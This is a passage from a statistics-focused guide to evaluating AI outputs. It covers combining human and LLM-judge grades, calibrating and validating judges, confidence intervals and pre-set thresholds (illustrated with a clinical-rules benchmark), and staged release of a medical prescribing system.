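| Median | 5 | 3 | Grades from raters who occasionally fail altogether |
| Majority vote | Pass | Fail | Routine pass-or-fail decisions |
| Lowest grade | 1 | 3 | Serious faults that only one rater may notice |
| Discussion | Depends on the reasons for the 1s | Probably 3 or 4 | Settling anchor outputs and costly decisions |

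The median protects against grades that have nothing to do with the output. LLM judges sometimes return a broken answer, which the grading software may record as a zero. In *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), this happened to one small judge on 33% of its samples from one dataset. Grades of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 0 have a mean of 3.4, but their median is 4. The easiest solution is to discard the zero, though software can't always distinguish a failed grade from a harsh one.

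Acharya and colleagues prove that, in theory, the mean's bias has no upper limit if even one judge can fail. On a scale of 1 to 5, however, one bad grade among five can move the mean by at most 0.8 points. In their tests, the geometric median, which extends the median to several qualities at once, reduced error by about 19% when they corrupted scores within the normal range. It reduced error much more when the corrupted scores were far outside that range, but software can reject such scores automatically. The mean was best for ordinary random error.

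Taking the median also hides a minority that is right. If two of five raters give a medical summary a 1 because they found a wrong dose, and the other three give it a 5, the median is still 5.

Majority voting has the same weakness, and it gets worse with more raters. If each rater independently judges correctly 80% of the time, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But if a fault is hard to see and each rater has only a 30% chance of noticing it, a majority of five will notice it only 16% of the time, which is worse than a single rater. The chance that at least one of the five notices it is 83%.

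Using the lowest grade takes advantage of that 83%, but it also makes the standard stricter with every added rater. If each rater wrongly fails 10% of good outputs, 41% of good outputs will get a failing grade from at least one of five independent raters. It is therefore better to treat a low grade on a serious criterion as a reason to check the output than to reject it automatically. When one doctor reports a wrong dose, someone can settle the question by checking the notes, whatever grades the other four doctors gave.

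Discussion lets raters share what they found, so if one rater spotted the wrong dose, the others can correct their grades. No formula for combining grades can do this. But raters may also give way to whoever is most senior or confident. After they have talked, five matching grades are no longer five independent pieces of evidence. Acharya and colleagues make a similar point about methods in which LLM judges debate, which give up independence by design. Raters should record their grades and reasons before the discussion so that the team can still measure their initial agreement.

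### When disagreement is evidence

Teams usually average grades because they see disagreement as noise. They assume that an output has one true grade, that raters miss it in different directions, and that the team should remove the differences. This is often right. If two agents overlook the word "replacement" in a summary of a refund request, their high grades are mistakes.

Supporters of the opposite view, which they call *perspectivism*, think people disagree because they see or need different things, especially when judging whether something is offensive. Korn and Welty show two comments that look identical if each gets a single majority label, although opinion on one leans much more clearly towards "toxic".

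If this view is right, there is no one true grade for the mean to approach. Suppose the agents who issue refunds gave the kettle summary a 5, while those who investigate slow replies gave it a 1 because they need to know about the ignored emails. If 60% of the agents issue refunds, the mean will settle at 3.4 as more agents grade the summary. If the shop hires more refund agents, bringing their share to 80%, the mean rises to 4.2 and the same summary passes a threshold of 4.

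In that case the shop should report the two groups' grades separately. It could then use the summary for refunds and ask the model for a different one for the agents who investigate replies. Alternatively, it could add the emails to the rubric so that one summary serves both groups.

Disagreement can also come from an unclear rubric. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, a non-expert and a professional team reached a kappa of only 0.17. The paper suggests that they differed partly because the instructions didn't specify how sceptical to be before calling a question "substantially resolved".

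A team can usually find out why its raters disagree. It can ask some of them to grade the same outputs again a week later without seeing their first grades. If their grades change, much of the disagreement is noise, and more raters will help. If each rater's grades stay the same but the raters still disagree, the team should compare their reasons. If they cite different needs, the team may have to keep separate scores. If they interpret a criterion differently, the rubric needs to be clearer. If one rater cites a fact that the others missed, the team should check it and correct the grades.

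## Language models as raters

Having several people grade every output soon gets expensive, so many teams use an LLM judge instead. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which administrative assistants took about five hours to grade 47 school essays. The RAND researchers estimate that a model takes less than a thousandth of the time and money. Some evaluations would hardly be possible without automated grading. BankerToolBench's grader, for example, checks about 15,000 criteria each time a model attempts the benchmark's 100 tasks.

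Teams often check how closely a judge's grades correlate with people's before relying on it. A high correlation doesn't show that the judge can apply a threshold, because a constant gap between two sets of grades doesn't affect their correlation. The same is true of the consistency form of the intraclass correlation. A judge whose grades correlate perfectly with people's may therefore fail outputs that they would pass.

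### Twelve judges grading the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit from August 2026, shows how large these gaps can be. Twelve models from four providers graded 977 students' practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and eleven of the models also graded 1,400 student essays in English. The table shows results for six of the models on the Brazilian essays.

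| Judge | Correlation with human scores | Average gap from human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.50 | +30 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.50 | −23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.51 | −56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.56 | −147 |
| Nova Lite | 0.47 | −148 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.53 | −189 |

All twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart. A team that chose the judge with the highest correlation would get Opus 4.6, which scores essays 147 points too low on average.

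The human scores came from essay-correction websites and may be too generous. That would shift all twelve gaps equally, so it can't explain why the judges differ so much from each other. Two trained raters graded each of the English essays, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will spread further than two people, but after allowing for that, the judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

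If the human scores are treated as correct, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays at a pass mark of 600 and wrongly passed 1%.

### What calibration can and can't correct

The simplest correction is to have people grade some anchor essays, measure how far the judge's scores differ from theirs on average, and adjust every score by that amount. If Nova Lite averages 148 points below people, an essay it scores at 470 is raised to 618 and passes. With 100 anchor essays, this correction cut wrongful failures from 56% to 10% of all essays, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%, so 26% of verdicts were still wrong.

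Whether calibration is an improvement depends on the cost of each mistake. A false acceptance costs the shop £90 and a false rejection costs it £10, so these error rates would cost £650 per 100 outputs before calibration and £1,540 after it. If both mistakes cost £10, calibration would reduce the cost from £570 to £260. Calibration only puts the judge's scores on the human scale, so the shop would still have to set a stricter threshold to reflect its costs.

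Using more than 10 anchors brings little benefit. Averaged over the judges, the typical error (root mean square) was 191 points without calibration, 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the remaining error comes from disagreement about individual essays, and adding the same number of points to every score can't correct that. In the audit, stretching the scores to match the spread of the human scores reduced the error to 154, but this gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

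A judge's severity may also depend on the quality of the work. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this is a statistical artefact. The top fifth includes essays that got a high human score by luck, and any second rater would tend to score those lower. To avoid this, the audit sorted the English essays by one trained rater's grades and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges still marked strong essays down more than weak ones in two of the four essay sets. They did not in the third, and the pattern reversed in the fourth. A team should therefore check the gap between a judge's scores and human scores separately for weak and strong outputs.

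A team also cannot reuse a correction from someone else's task. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed which judges were strictest, though rewording the Portuguese one had little effect.

### Repeated calls and new versions

A model's answers usually vary from one call to the next, and how much they vary depends partly on a setting called *temperature*. Averaging the scores from several calls gives a steadier result but, as with human raters, does not remove any bias.

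In the audit, differences between repeated calls accounted for only 8% of the total variation in scores, which is all that more calls could remove. Differences in severity between judges accounted for 17%, and judges' disagreements about particular essays for another 14%. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between calls, depending on the judge, and changed average scores by no more than 9 points. Even after averaging three calls, the best judge was less accurate on three of the four English essay sets than one trained rater was at matching the other. Adding different judges may not help much either, since their errors tend to overlap.

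These judges had to give a score without writing out their reasoning first, and newer models may agree with people more closely. But a team can't assume that a newer version will be equally strict:

| Change of version | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

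If a team switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two releases of its system, the new release would appear much worse even if its outputs hadn't changed. The judges all ran on one hosted service, so some of the shifts may come from the software that runs the models. Calibrating each version on 100 anchor essays removed the 133-point drop on average, and the remaining difference was usually within 13 points.

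### Judges that use a scale out of order

In *Rating the Raters*, also from August 2026, language models graded social media comments written by people rather than model outputs. Human raters had already answered ten questions about each comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. Earlier researchers had used a many-facet Rasch model to place the comments and questions on one scale of hatefulness. The new study kept those positions fixed and had nine models answer the same questions about 70 comments to measure how strict each model was compared with people.

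All nine models were more likely than the median person to mark comments as hateful, but this varied by question. They were more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" than their other answers predicted, and mostly less likely than predicted to mark a comment as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. A single correction for each model would therefore be wrong for some questions.

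Reversing the order of the questions also made four of the nine models significantly less likely to mark comments as hateful. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing a given answer over the next milder one fell by nearly half.

The study also used a larger set of 5,990 comments to check how the models used the scale. Most questions had five possible answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree". Each step up the scale should require a more hateful comment than the step before. The models' steps were out of order on dehumanisation, violence and genocide. If moving from "neutral" to "agree" takes a more hateful comment than moving from "agree" to "strongly agree", "agree" is never the most likely answer. A threshold at "agree" would then produce nearly the same results as one at "strongly agree".

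Agreement between the models didn't reveal the problem, because judges can agree closely while all skipping the same levels. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758 on the violence question. The usual remedy is to merge levels that don't work. People had also misused the five levels of the genocide question, so the original researchers had reduced them to two.

### Do elaborate graders work better?

Dev and colleagues compared a simple way of using an LLM judge with four elaborate ones. In the simple method, the model reads the rubric and the response in one prompt and returns a grade. In the others, the researchers

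- had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail
- had the judge check each required item in a separate call
- split the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria
- used software to search for a better prompt.

The table shows the average distance between GPT-4.1's grades and experts' grades, as a percentage of the scale. Unlike a correlation, this measure counts consistently harsh grading as an error.

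| Method | School essays | Biology answers | Replies to harmful requests | DNA-ordering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rubric | 13.4% | 12.0% | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Rewritten rubric | 13.1% | 12.9% | 43.6% | 13.3% |
| Separate items | – | 14.4% | – | 8.6% |
| Weighted criteria | 13.6% | – | 23.5% | – |
| Prompt search | 20.2% | 12.2% | 46.9% | 18.8% |
| Non-expert people | 15.9% | 18.7% | – | – |

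The simple rubric was best or nearly best on every task, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. Their headline result is a 9 to 25 percentage point reduction in error relative to weaker grading models, not to the elaborate methods.

Some of the elaborate methods seem to have failed outright. With the rewritten rubric, four of the five models had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% on replies to harmful requests. This suggests that something in that rubric led all four to the same wrong grades, and a better rewrite might have worked. Separate items helped the three smaller models on biology answers, reducing Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%.

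Separate calls can also help when a team needs a grade for each quality. In the essay audit, grading each of five qualities in its own call roughly halved the halo effect. However, the RAND results suggest that such extra work may not improve the overall grade.

The comparison with people is less certain, because only three people graded each set. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, GPT-4.1's error was 3 points lower than theirs on essays and 1.5 points lower on biology answers, though the biology difference wasn't statistically significant. The human graders were not experts, so the study supports replacing non-expert graders with a model judge but doesn't show that a model can replace a biologist. The cost advantage is much clearer, since people would cost more than 400 times as much as the model even at the lower rates of an online work platform.

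### The alternative annotator test

Perfect accuracy is too much to ask of a judge when people disagree among themselves. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose testing whether the judge matches a group of raters about as well as one of its own members does. The test has four steps:

1. At least three people and the judge grade the same 50 to 100 outputs.
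2. The team leaves out one person and counts how often the judge's grade is at least as close to the others' grades as that person's is. It then counts how often the person's grade is at least as close as the judge's. Ties count for both.
3. A significance test checks whether the judge's share exceeds the person's share minus a margin. The margin is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
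4. The team repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose agents A, B and C and a judge each pass or fail 100 complaint summaries. The judge's verdict is closer than A's to those of B and C on 9 summaries, A's is closer on 11, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 89% and A's is 91%. The 2-point gap has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the true gap is very unlikely to be as large as the 15-point margin for skilled raters, and the judge succeeds against A. If it also succeeds against B but not C, it passes the test, having succeeded against two of the three agents.

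The margin reflects how much more people cost than a model, so it is widest for experts. That makes sense for a budget, but it means a judge can replace experts even if it is noticeably worse than they are, perhaps on the tasks where mistakes do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues suggest requiring the judge to beat more than half of the people when the stakes are high.

The basic test is also too easy to pass when nearly all outputs are good. Suppose 5 of the 100 summaries are bad, all three agents catch them, and the judge approves all 100. Whichever agent is left out, that agent is closer than the judge to the other two on 5 summaries and ties with it on 95. The judge is only 5 points behind, with a standard error of about 2, so it passes the test even though it caught none of the bad summaries. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified test for such unbalanced data.

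Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, extend the method to cases where different people grade different outputs. Their test, from November 2026, works as follows:

1. Software draws a random sample of the outputs, in which an output can appear more than once, and three human grades for each.
2. It replaces one of the three grades with the judge's.
3. It measures agreement before and after the replacement, usually with Krippendorff's alpha.
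4. It repeats this hundreds of times. The judge passes if the loss of agreement stays within a margin in at least 95% of the samples.

With three grades per output, the margin is

margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If human agreement is 0.60, the margin is 0.04, so agreement must stay above 0.56 after the replacement. The judge that passed every summary would fail this test. The three agents agreed perfectly, so the margin is zero. Replacing one of them with the judge on all 100 summaries lowers alpha from 1 to about 0.48.

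Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 when the researchers chose the best prompt for each. The second figure may be slightly too high, since trying several prompts gives a model more chances to pass by luck. Results depended heavily on the task. Every model tested passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness. The test often needed only about 100 items.

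One image dataset had known correct labels, so the researchers could use it to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that matched or exceeded human accuracy passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### Rater equivalence

A team that averages several people's grades may want to know how many of them a judge can replace. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, call this number the judge's *rater equivalence*. To calculate it, a team would

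1. have several people grade the same outputs
2. set one person's grades aside and score how well the judge predicts them
3. combine the grades of one, two, three or more of the other people, and score how well each panel predicts the same grades
4. repeat with different people set aside, average the scores, and find the panel size that matches the judge.

Suppose one person scores 0.70 on average, a panel of two scores 0.76 and a panel of three scores 0.79. A model judge that scores 0.775 is halfway between the two panels, so it is equivalent to 2.5 raters. That is, it does as well as using two people on half the outputs and three on the rest.

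Resnick and colleagues applied the method to three older systems, none of them an LLM judge. A program that detected personal attacks in Wikipedia comments was equivalent to 7.63 raters after calibration and 4.24 before it. A program that judged the credibility of news was equivalent to only 0.48 raters, so one person's ratings of half the items would have been about as informative. Reddit votes, which numbered in the hundreds or thousands for most images, predicted which of two images a person would prefer about as well as 2.39 raters did.

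The result depends on how the team combines the human grades. With a cruder method, which treated one person's vote as nearly certain, the Reddit votes appeared to be worth 11.41 raters. The votes were no more informative under this method, but the human panels did worse. A claim that a judge is worth ten people is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the ten people's grades were combined.

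### When people are a low standard

Both the replacement tests and rater equivalence treat human grades as the standard, which seems too easy to meet if the raters barely agree. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a judge that gave random labels began to pass their test when human agreement fell below 0.1. Agreement was also below 0.1 in some of their real datasets, including one on preferences between synthetic voices, where it was 0.01.

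Omar and colleagues reply that the test shows only whether replacing a person makes the grades worse. If the human grades contain almost no shared information, the team loses little by replacing them but gains nothing useful either. They therefore recommend using the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and always reporting that agreement with the result. In the original test, by contrast, poor agreement makes a judge less likely to pass, because the noise makes it harder to show that the judge is good enough.

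This reply deals with random judges, but agreement of 0.2 is still very low for a release decision. In the earlier example, the two raters with a kappa of 0.37 gave opposite verdicts on one summary in five. A shop whose agents agree that poorly should clarify its rubric before it tests a judge.

A judge can agree closely with people and still be inaccurate if it makes the same mistakes they do. Resnick and colleagues give an example in which human labels are right 90% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with 90% of the labels, but so could a judge that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeated every human mistake and added some of its own. Where the truth can be checked, as with a dose in a patient's notes, they advise testing the judge against the truth rather than people's opinions.

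### Checks for a team that uses a judge

A team needs its own **anchor outputs**, graded with its own rubric. For example, a shop that summarizes customer complaints could start with 100 summaries, including plenty that are bad or near the threshold. It could use half to calibrate the model judge and the other half to count how many bad summaries the judge passes and how many good ones it fails. If the errors are mostly near the threshold, staff can grade those summaries and leave the clear cases to the judge.

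The shop should also **keep the same version** of the judge, along with the same prompt, rubric and temperature. Some model names point to whatever version the provider currently offers, so a dated version is safer where one exists. A dated version may still become unavailable. During the essay audit, the provider withdrew the researchers' access to Claude Sonnet 4 before it had graded the English essays. If the shop keeps its old outputs, it can regrade them with a new judge and compare past and present systems fairly.

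Regrading the anchors on a schedule can catch unannounced changes to the model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, regrading 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, a drop of 19 points, took about 100 essays. If the changes in individual essays' scores have a standard deviation of 47 points, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of 10.5 points, so a 19-point drop could easily be chance. With 100 essays, the standard error is 4.7 points and the drop is clear.

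When the judge changes, the shop should grade the anchors with both versions if it still can, recalculate the correction, and avoid mixing old and new scores in one trend. It should also replace some anchors with recent outputs from time to time, because a new summarising model may make mistakes that none of the old anchors contain. Steady grades on the old anchors wouldn't show whether the judge can catch those mistakes.

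## Deciding from a limited sample whether the threshold is met

Even when every grade is accurate, the pass rate in a sample can differ from the system's true pass rate, which is its rate over all the complaints it will ever summarise. Suppose the shop requires 90% of its complaint summaries to be adequate, and the true pass rate is 88%. A random sample of 100 summaries will still have a pass rate of at least 90% about a third of the time, and the shop would then release a system that misses its requirement.

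A *confidence interval* is a range of true pass rates that are reasonably compatible with the sample. If a team drew many random samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true rate. Comparing the interval with the threshold leads to one of three verdicts:

- *Pass* if the whole interval lies above the threshold.
- *Fail* if the whole interval lies below it.
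- *Undecided* if the threshold falls inside the interval.

With 92 passes out of 100, the interval runs from 85% to 96%, so the shop can't tell whether its system meets a 90% threshold. It could grade more summaries, or keep its agents checking every one in the meantime.

### AusClinBench: 127 right out of 137

Epstein (2026) used these verdicts in *AusClinBench* to test whether the best AI model knows the rules that Australian doctors must follow. Epstein, a general practitioner in Melbourne, wrote 142 questions on topics such as which medicines the government subsidises and which services a doctor may bill. One question asks whether a clinic may quote patients' Google reviews on its website, and what the maximum fine is for an individual. The correct answers are no and $60,000. A program marks each answer right or wrong, so rater bias doesn't affect the scores.

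Five questions have no settled answer and Epstein scored them separately, which leaves 137. Of the 28 models, GPT-6 Astra Pro did best, with 127 right, or 92.7%. Epstein used the Wilson interval, which for an observed rate p in a sample of n is

[ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 127 out of 137, the steps are:

1. z²/n is 3.84/137 = 0.0280, and half of that is 0.0140.
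2. The centre of the interval is (0.9270 + 0.0140) / 1.0280 = 0.9154.
3. Under the square root, 0.9270 × 0.0730 / 137 is 0.000494 and z²/4n² is 0.000051. They add up to 0.000545, and the square root is 0.0233.
4. The interval extends 1.96 × 0.0233 / 1.0280 = 0.0445 to either side of the centre.

The interval therefore runs from 87.1% to 96.0%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 88.3% to 97.1%, but this formula is unreliable near 100%. For a perfect score of 137 out of 137, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval for the same score runs from 97.3% to 100%.

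Epstein first set the threshold at 90% and later raised it to 95%. Both values lie inside the interval, so the verdict is undecided with either threshold. The table shows how many correct answers out of 137 each verdict would require.

| Threshold | Fail | Undecided | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 116 or fewer | 117 to 130 | 131 or more |
| 95% | 125 or fewer | 126 to 135 | 136 or 137 |

More questions would narrow the interval, but slowly, since halving its width takes about four times as many. If the observed rate stays at p, the number of questions at which the interval just excludes a threshold T is

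n = z² × T(1 − T) / (T − p)²

For T = 0.95 and p = 0.927, n is about 345 questions; Epstein gives about 350. Showing that the model is above 90% would take about 475. These sample sizes are often too small, because if the model's true rate is 92.7%, its observed rate on 350 new questions will be higher than that about half the time, and the verdict will then usually stay undecided. An 80% chance of a "fail" verdict at the 95% threshold would take nearly 800 questions.

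### What the interval leaves out

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for mistakes in the answer key. Epstein wrote the whole key, and nobody has independently reviewed it yet. If two of the model's 127 answers marked right turned out to be wrong, its interval would be 85.3% to 94.9% and the verdict at the 95% threshold would change to "fail".

The interval also applies only to questions like those in the sample. Epstein chose rules that are precise, checkable and easy to get wrong, and 37% of the questions are about billing. GPT-6 Astra Pro got 79.2% on the rules for subsidised medicines and at least 92.3% in every other area, so its overall rate would change with the mix of questions. A shop can avoid this problem by drawing its sample at random from real complaints.

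The sample should also come from the system that people will use. These scores are for models working from memory. When Epstein included the relevant rule in the request, every model got at least 90% right on the questions where he could compare results with and without the rule. A product that reliably looks up the rules might do much better than the model alone.

### Fixing the threshold beforehand

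Epstein set the 90% threshold in July 2026, before he ran any model. In the first release, the best model's whole interval lay below 90%, so the verdict was "fail". He then tested more models, some of which did better. In September, knowing the new results, he raised the threshold to 95%.

He discloses this, along with a reason to be suspicious of it. A "fail" verdict would mean that the project continued, and the higher threshold made that verdict more likely. He justifies the change by arguing that an error rate of one in ten is too high for a rule that decides a subsidy, a bill or a vaccine. That is a reasonable case for 95%, but it was just as good in July, when the stakes for patients were the same and the scores were different.

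Anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the interval can choose the verdict. With an interval from 87.1% to 96.0%, a threshold of 85% gives a pass, 90% gives no decision and 97% gives a fail, and someone could defend any of the three. Setting the threshold beforehand, by any method, prevents this. Epstein's change did little harm because the current verdict is the same at 90% and 95%, and he reports both.

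A later change is legitimate if the reason for it would hold whatever the scores had been. For example, Epstein corrected his answer to a question about how long an Aboriginal teenager should take preventive medicine after acute rheumatic fever. His answer key followed a 2017 source, but the national guideline had changed in 2020, so 19 of the 28 models lost the point for giving the current answer. The correction raised the leading model's score from 126 to 127, which made a "fail" verdict harder to reach and so went against Epstein's own interest.

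Corrections can still be selective. A team that rechecks only the answers marked wrong for its favourite model will find only grading errors whose correction raises the model's score, so it should also recheck some of the answers marked right. A change in how the outputs are used can also justify a new threshold. If the shop starts issuing refunds automatically from the summaries, false acceptances will cost it more, so a stricter threshold makes sense. The shop should then grade a fresh sample and report the result under both the old and new thresholds.

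### The best of many, and repeated looks

Epstein points out that his leading model has the highest of 28 scores, so it is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck. The same applies when a team tries several prompts and keeps the best. If ten prompts each have a true pass rate of 88%, and each is tested on a separate sample of 100 outputs, the chance that at least one scores 90% or more is about 98%. Testing the winning prompt again on new outputs removes this bias, as long as the team ignores the first score.

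A team that keeps adding outputs until it gets a verdict is also more likely to get a wrong one. If a system's true rate is exactly at the threshold, a single 95% interval will wrongly exclude that rate about 5% of the time. If the team recalculates the interval after each of five equal batches and stops at the first verdict, the chance of a wrong verdict rises to about 14%. AusClinBench's rule is to add more questions when the result is undecided, with no maximum, and Epstein acknowledges that this would increase the error rate.

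The simplest solution is to fix the sample size in advance. Another is the *sequential probability ratio test*, which lets the team check the results after every output. The team chooses a pass rate it would call good, such as 95%, and one it would call bad, such as 85%. It then keeps a running total, to which each pass adds log(0.95/0.85), or 0.11, and each failure adds log(0.05/0.15), or −1.10. For error rates of about 5%, the team accepts the system when the total reaches 2.94 and rejects it at −2.94. If the first 27 outputs all pass, the system is accepted. Each failure adds about ten to the passes required, and three failures at the start are enough to reject the system. The test is quick because it only separates good systems from bad ones, so a system with a true pass rate of 90% could be either accepted or rejected.

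### Rare faults

For a serious fault, such as a wrong dose, the sample may contain no failures at all. If the fault occurs in a share q of outputs, the chance that n outputs in a row are free of it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

q ≈ 3/n

If a random sample of n outputs contains no faults, the 95% upper confidence limit on the fault rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The limit is therefore about 3% for 100 outputs without a fault and about 1% for 300.

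Whether 300 clean outputs exclude a rate of 1% depends on how the 5% risk of error is split. The rule of three puts all of it at the upper end, and the exact limit is then 0.99%. A 95% interval normally puts 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n, or 1.2% for 300 outputs. By that stricter standard, which matches the intervals used for the three verdicts, excluding 1% would take about 370 clean outputs.

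The rule also shows how large a test must be before a model can pass it. The junior doctors in the earlier example got a dose wrong in one summary out of 200. To show that a model does better, the hospital needs 600 summaries without a wrong dose (3/600 = 0.5%). Even a model with a true error rate of one in 1,000 has only a 55% chance of achieving this. If one wrong dose turns up, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the hospital needs about 950 summaries in total with no second error.

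These limits hold only if raters catch every fault. If raters notice only 30% of wrong doses and find none in 300 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3.3%. For a serious fault, the hospital would do better to have a pharmacist check 300 doses against the notes than to have busy readers skim 1,000 summaries. It could also sample more heavily from notes where an error would be most dangerous, such as those that mention methotrexate, and report that group separately.

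### Showing that a replacement is no worse

A shop that wants to switch to a cheaper model may only need to know that the new summaries are about as good as the old ones. The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show this, because a small test rarely finds one even when the new summaries are worse. If the shop switches whenever the difference isn't significant, grading fewer outputs makes it more likely to approve a bad replacement.

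A *non-inferiority test* avoids this. The shop first chooses the largest drop in pass rate it would tolerate, called the *margin*. It then calculates a confidence interval for the new model's pass rate minus the old model's, and accepts the new model only if the interval excludes any drop larger than the margin. With a margin of 3 percentage points, the shop would tolerate up to 150 more bad summaries in every 5,000.

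In each test below, the old model passes 92% of the time and the new one 91%.

| Test | Interval for the difference | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100 complaints for each model | −8.7 to +6.7 points | Undecided |
| 500 complaints for each model | −4.5 to +2.5 points | Undecided |
| 2,000 complaints for each model | −2.7 to +0.7 points | No worse, within the margin |
| The same 500 complaints for both | −2.9 to +0.9 points | No worse, within the margin |

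None of these differences is statistically significant, but only the last two tests rule out a loss of more than 3 points. The last row assumes that both models pass 446 of the complaints, only the old one passes 14, only the new one passes 9 and both fail 31. The standard error then depends on the 23 complaints where the models differ:

√[ 23/500 − (5/500)² ] / √500 = 0.0096

and 1.96 times that is 1.9 points. Using the same complaints for both models helps because hard complaints lower both scores together, which doesn't affect the difference.

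The shop should base the margin on how large a drop in quality it can accept, and should set it before the test for the same reason it sets a threshold beforehand. Small losses can also add up over repeated replacements. If each new model passes the test but is 2 points worse than the one before, the fourth replacement will be 8 points worse than the original. The shop can prevent this by always comparing new models with the original model's results, or by also requiring a minimum pass rate.

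### One success and dependable success

A pass rate from one attempt per request doesn't show whether the model would succeed again. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four closely related versions. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

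The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. With four tries and credit for any success, they reached 100% on the families. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and related versions, they averaged 85.8%, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The questions were harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because each family was based on a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The scores therefore overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. But they are good evidence that a model can score close to 100% on single tries and still be unreliable on a noticeable share of questions.

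A single-try pass rate doesn't show what share of requests a model can handle dependably. A model with a 97% pass rate will succeed four times in a row on about 89% of requests (0.97⁴) if it fails at random, but on 97% if it always fails on the same 3%. Telling these cases apart requires trying each request more than once. In BankerToolBench, GPT-5.4's pass rate fell only from 16% to 13% when all three attempts had to pass. If its failures had been random, the rate would have fallen below 1%, so its successes were mostly on tasks it could do dependably.

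How much consistency matters depends on the use. The shop summarises each complaint only once, so with a 97% pass rate, 97% of customers get an adequate summary, whether or not a second attempt would have succeeded. Consistency matters more when many customers ask the same question and should get the same answer, or when a job has several steps and one failure spoils the result. The 100% figure matters only if someone can pick the right answer out of four.

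As with repeated grades, four attempts at each of 100 complaints don't count as 400 independent outputs when a team calculates an interval. A single run also doesn't show how much results vary between runs. When Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions, 8 of its 284 results changed, and his intervals don't account for this variation.

### Gathering evidence during use

Tests before release can't be large enough to reveal every rare fault, so some of the evidence has to come from use. In a *staged release*, people check everything at first and check less as the evidence builds up. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the stages as the company describes them:

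| Stage | Patients | Check by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily review in the pilot's second stage and review of a weekly sample in the third. To move to the next stage, the company must get the state's written approval and meet targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events.

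Meeting these targets is weaker evidence than it may seem. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the interval for the true agreement rate runs from 89% to 98%. A "pass" verdict at 95% would require agreement on all 100. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and if none of 500 does, about 0.6%. Neither limit would be low enough for a dangerous drug. But Nolla's system can choose only from preapproved topical treatments and doesn't handle severe acne, so the risk was already low. Physicians also stop bad prescriptions in the first stage, so collecting the evidence does little harm.

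Agreement may also be too high if the physicians see the system's choice before they make their own. Nolla says that clinicians had already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. A fairer test would have some physicians prescribe from the same photographs and answers without seeing the system's choice.

The third stage depends on faults becoming apparent on their own. Suppose the system issues 5,000 prescriptions and one in 1,000 is harmful. A random 10% sample has only a 41% chance of including any of the five harmful ones. The review of every side effect will catch some of the others, but it will miss a case where the system treats another skin condition as acne and the patient doesn't complain.

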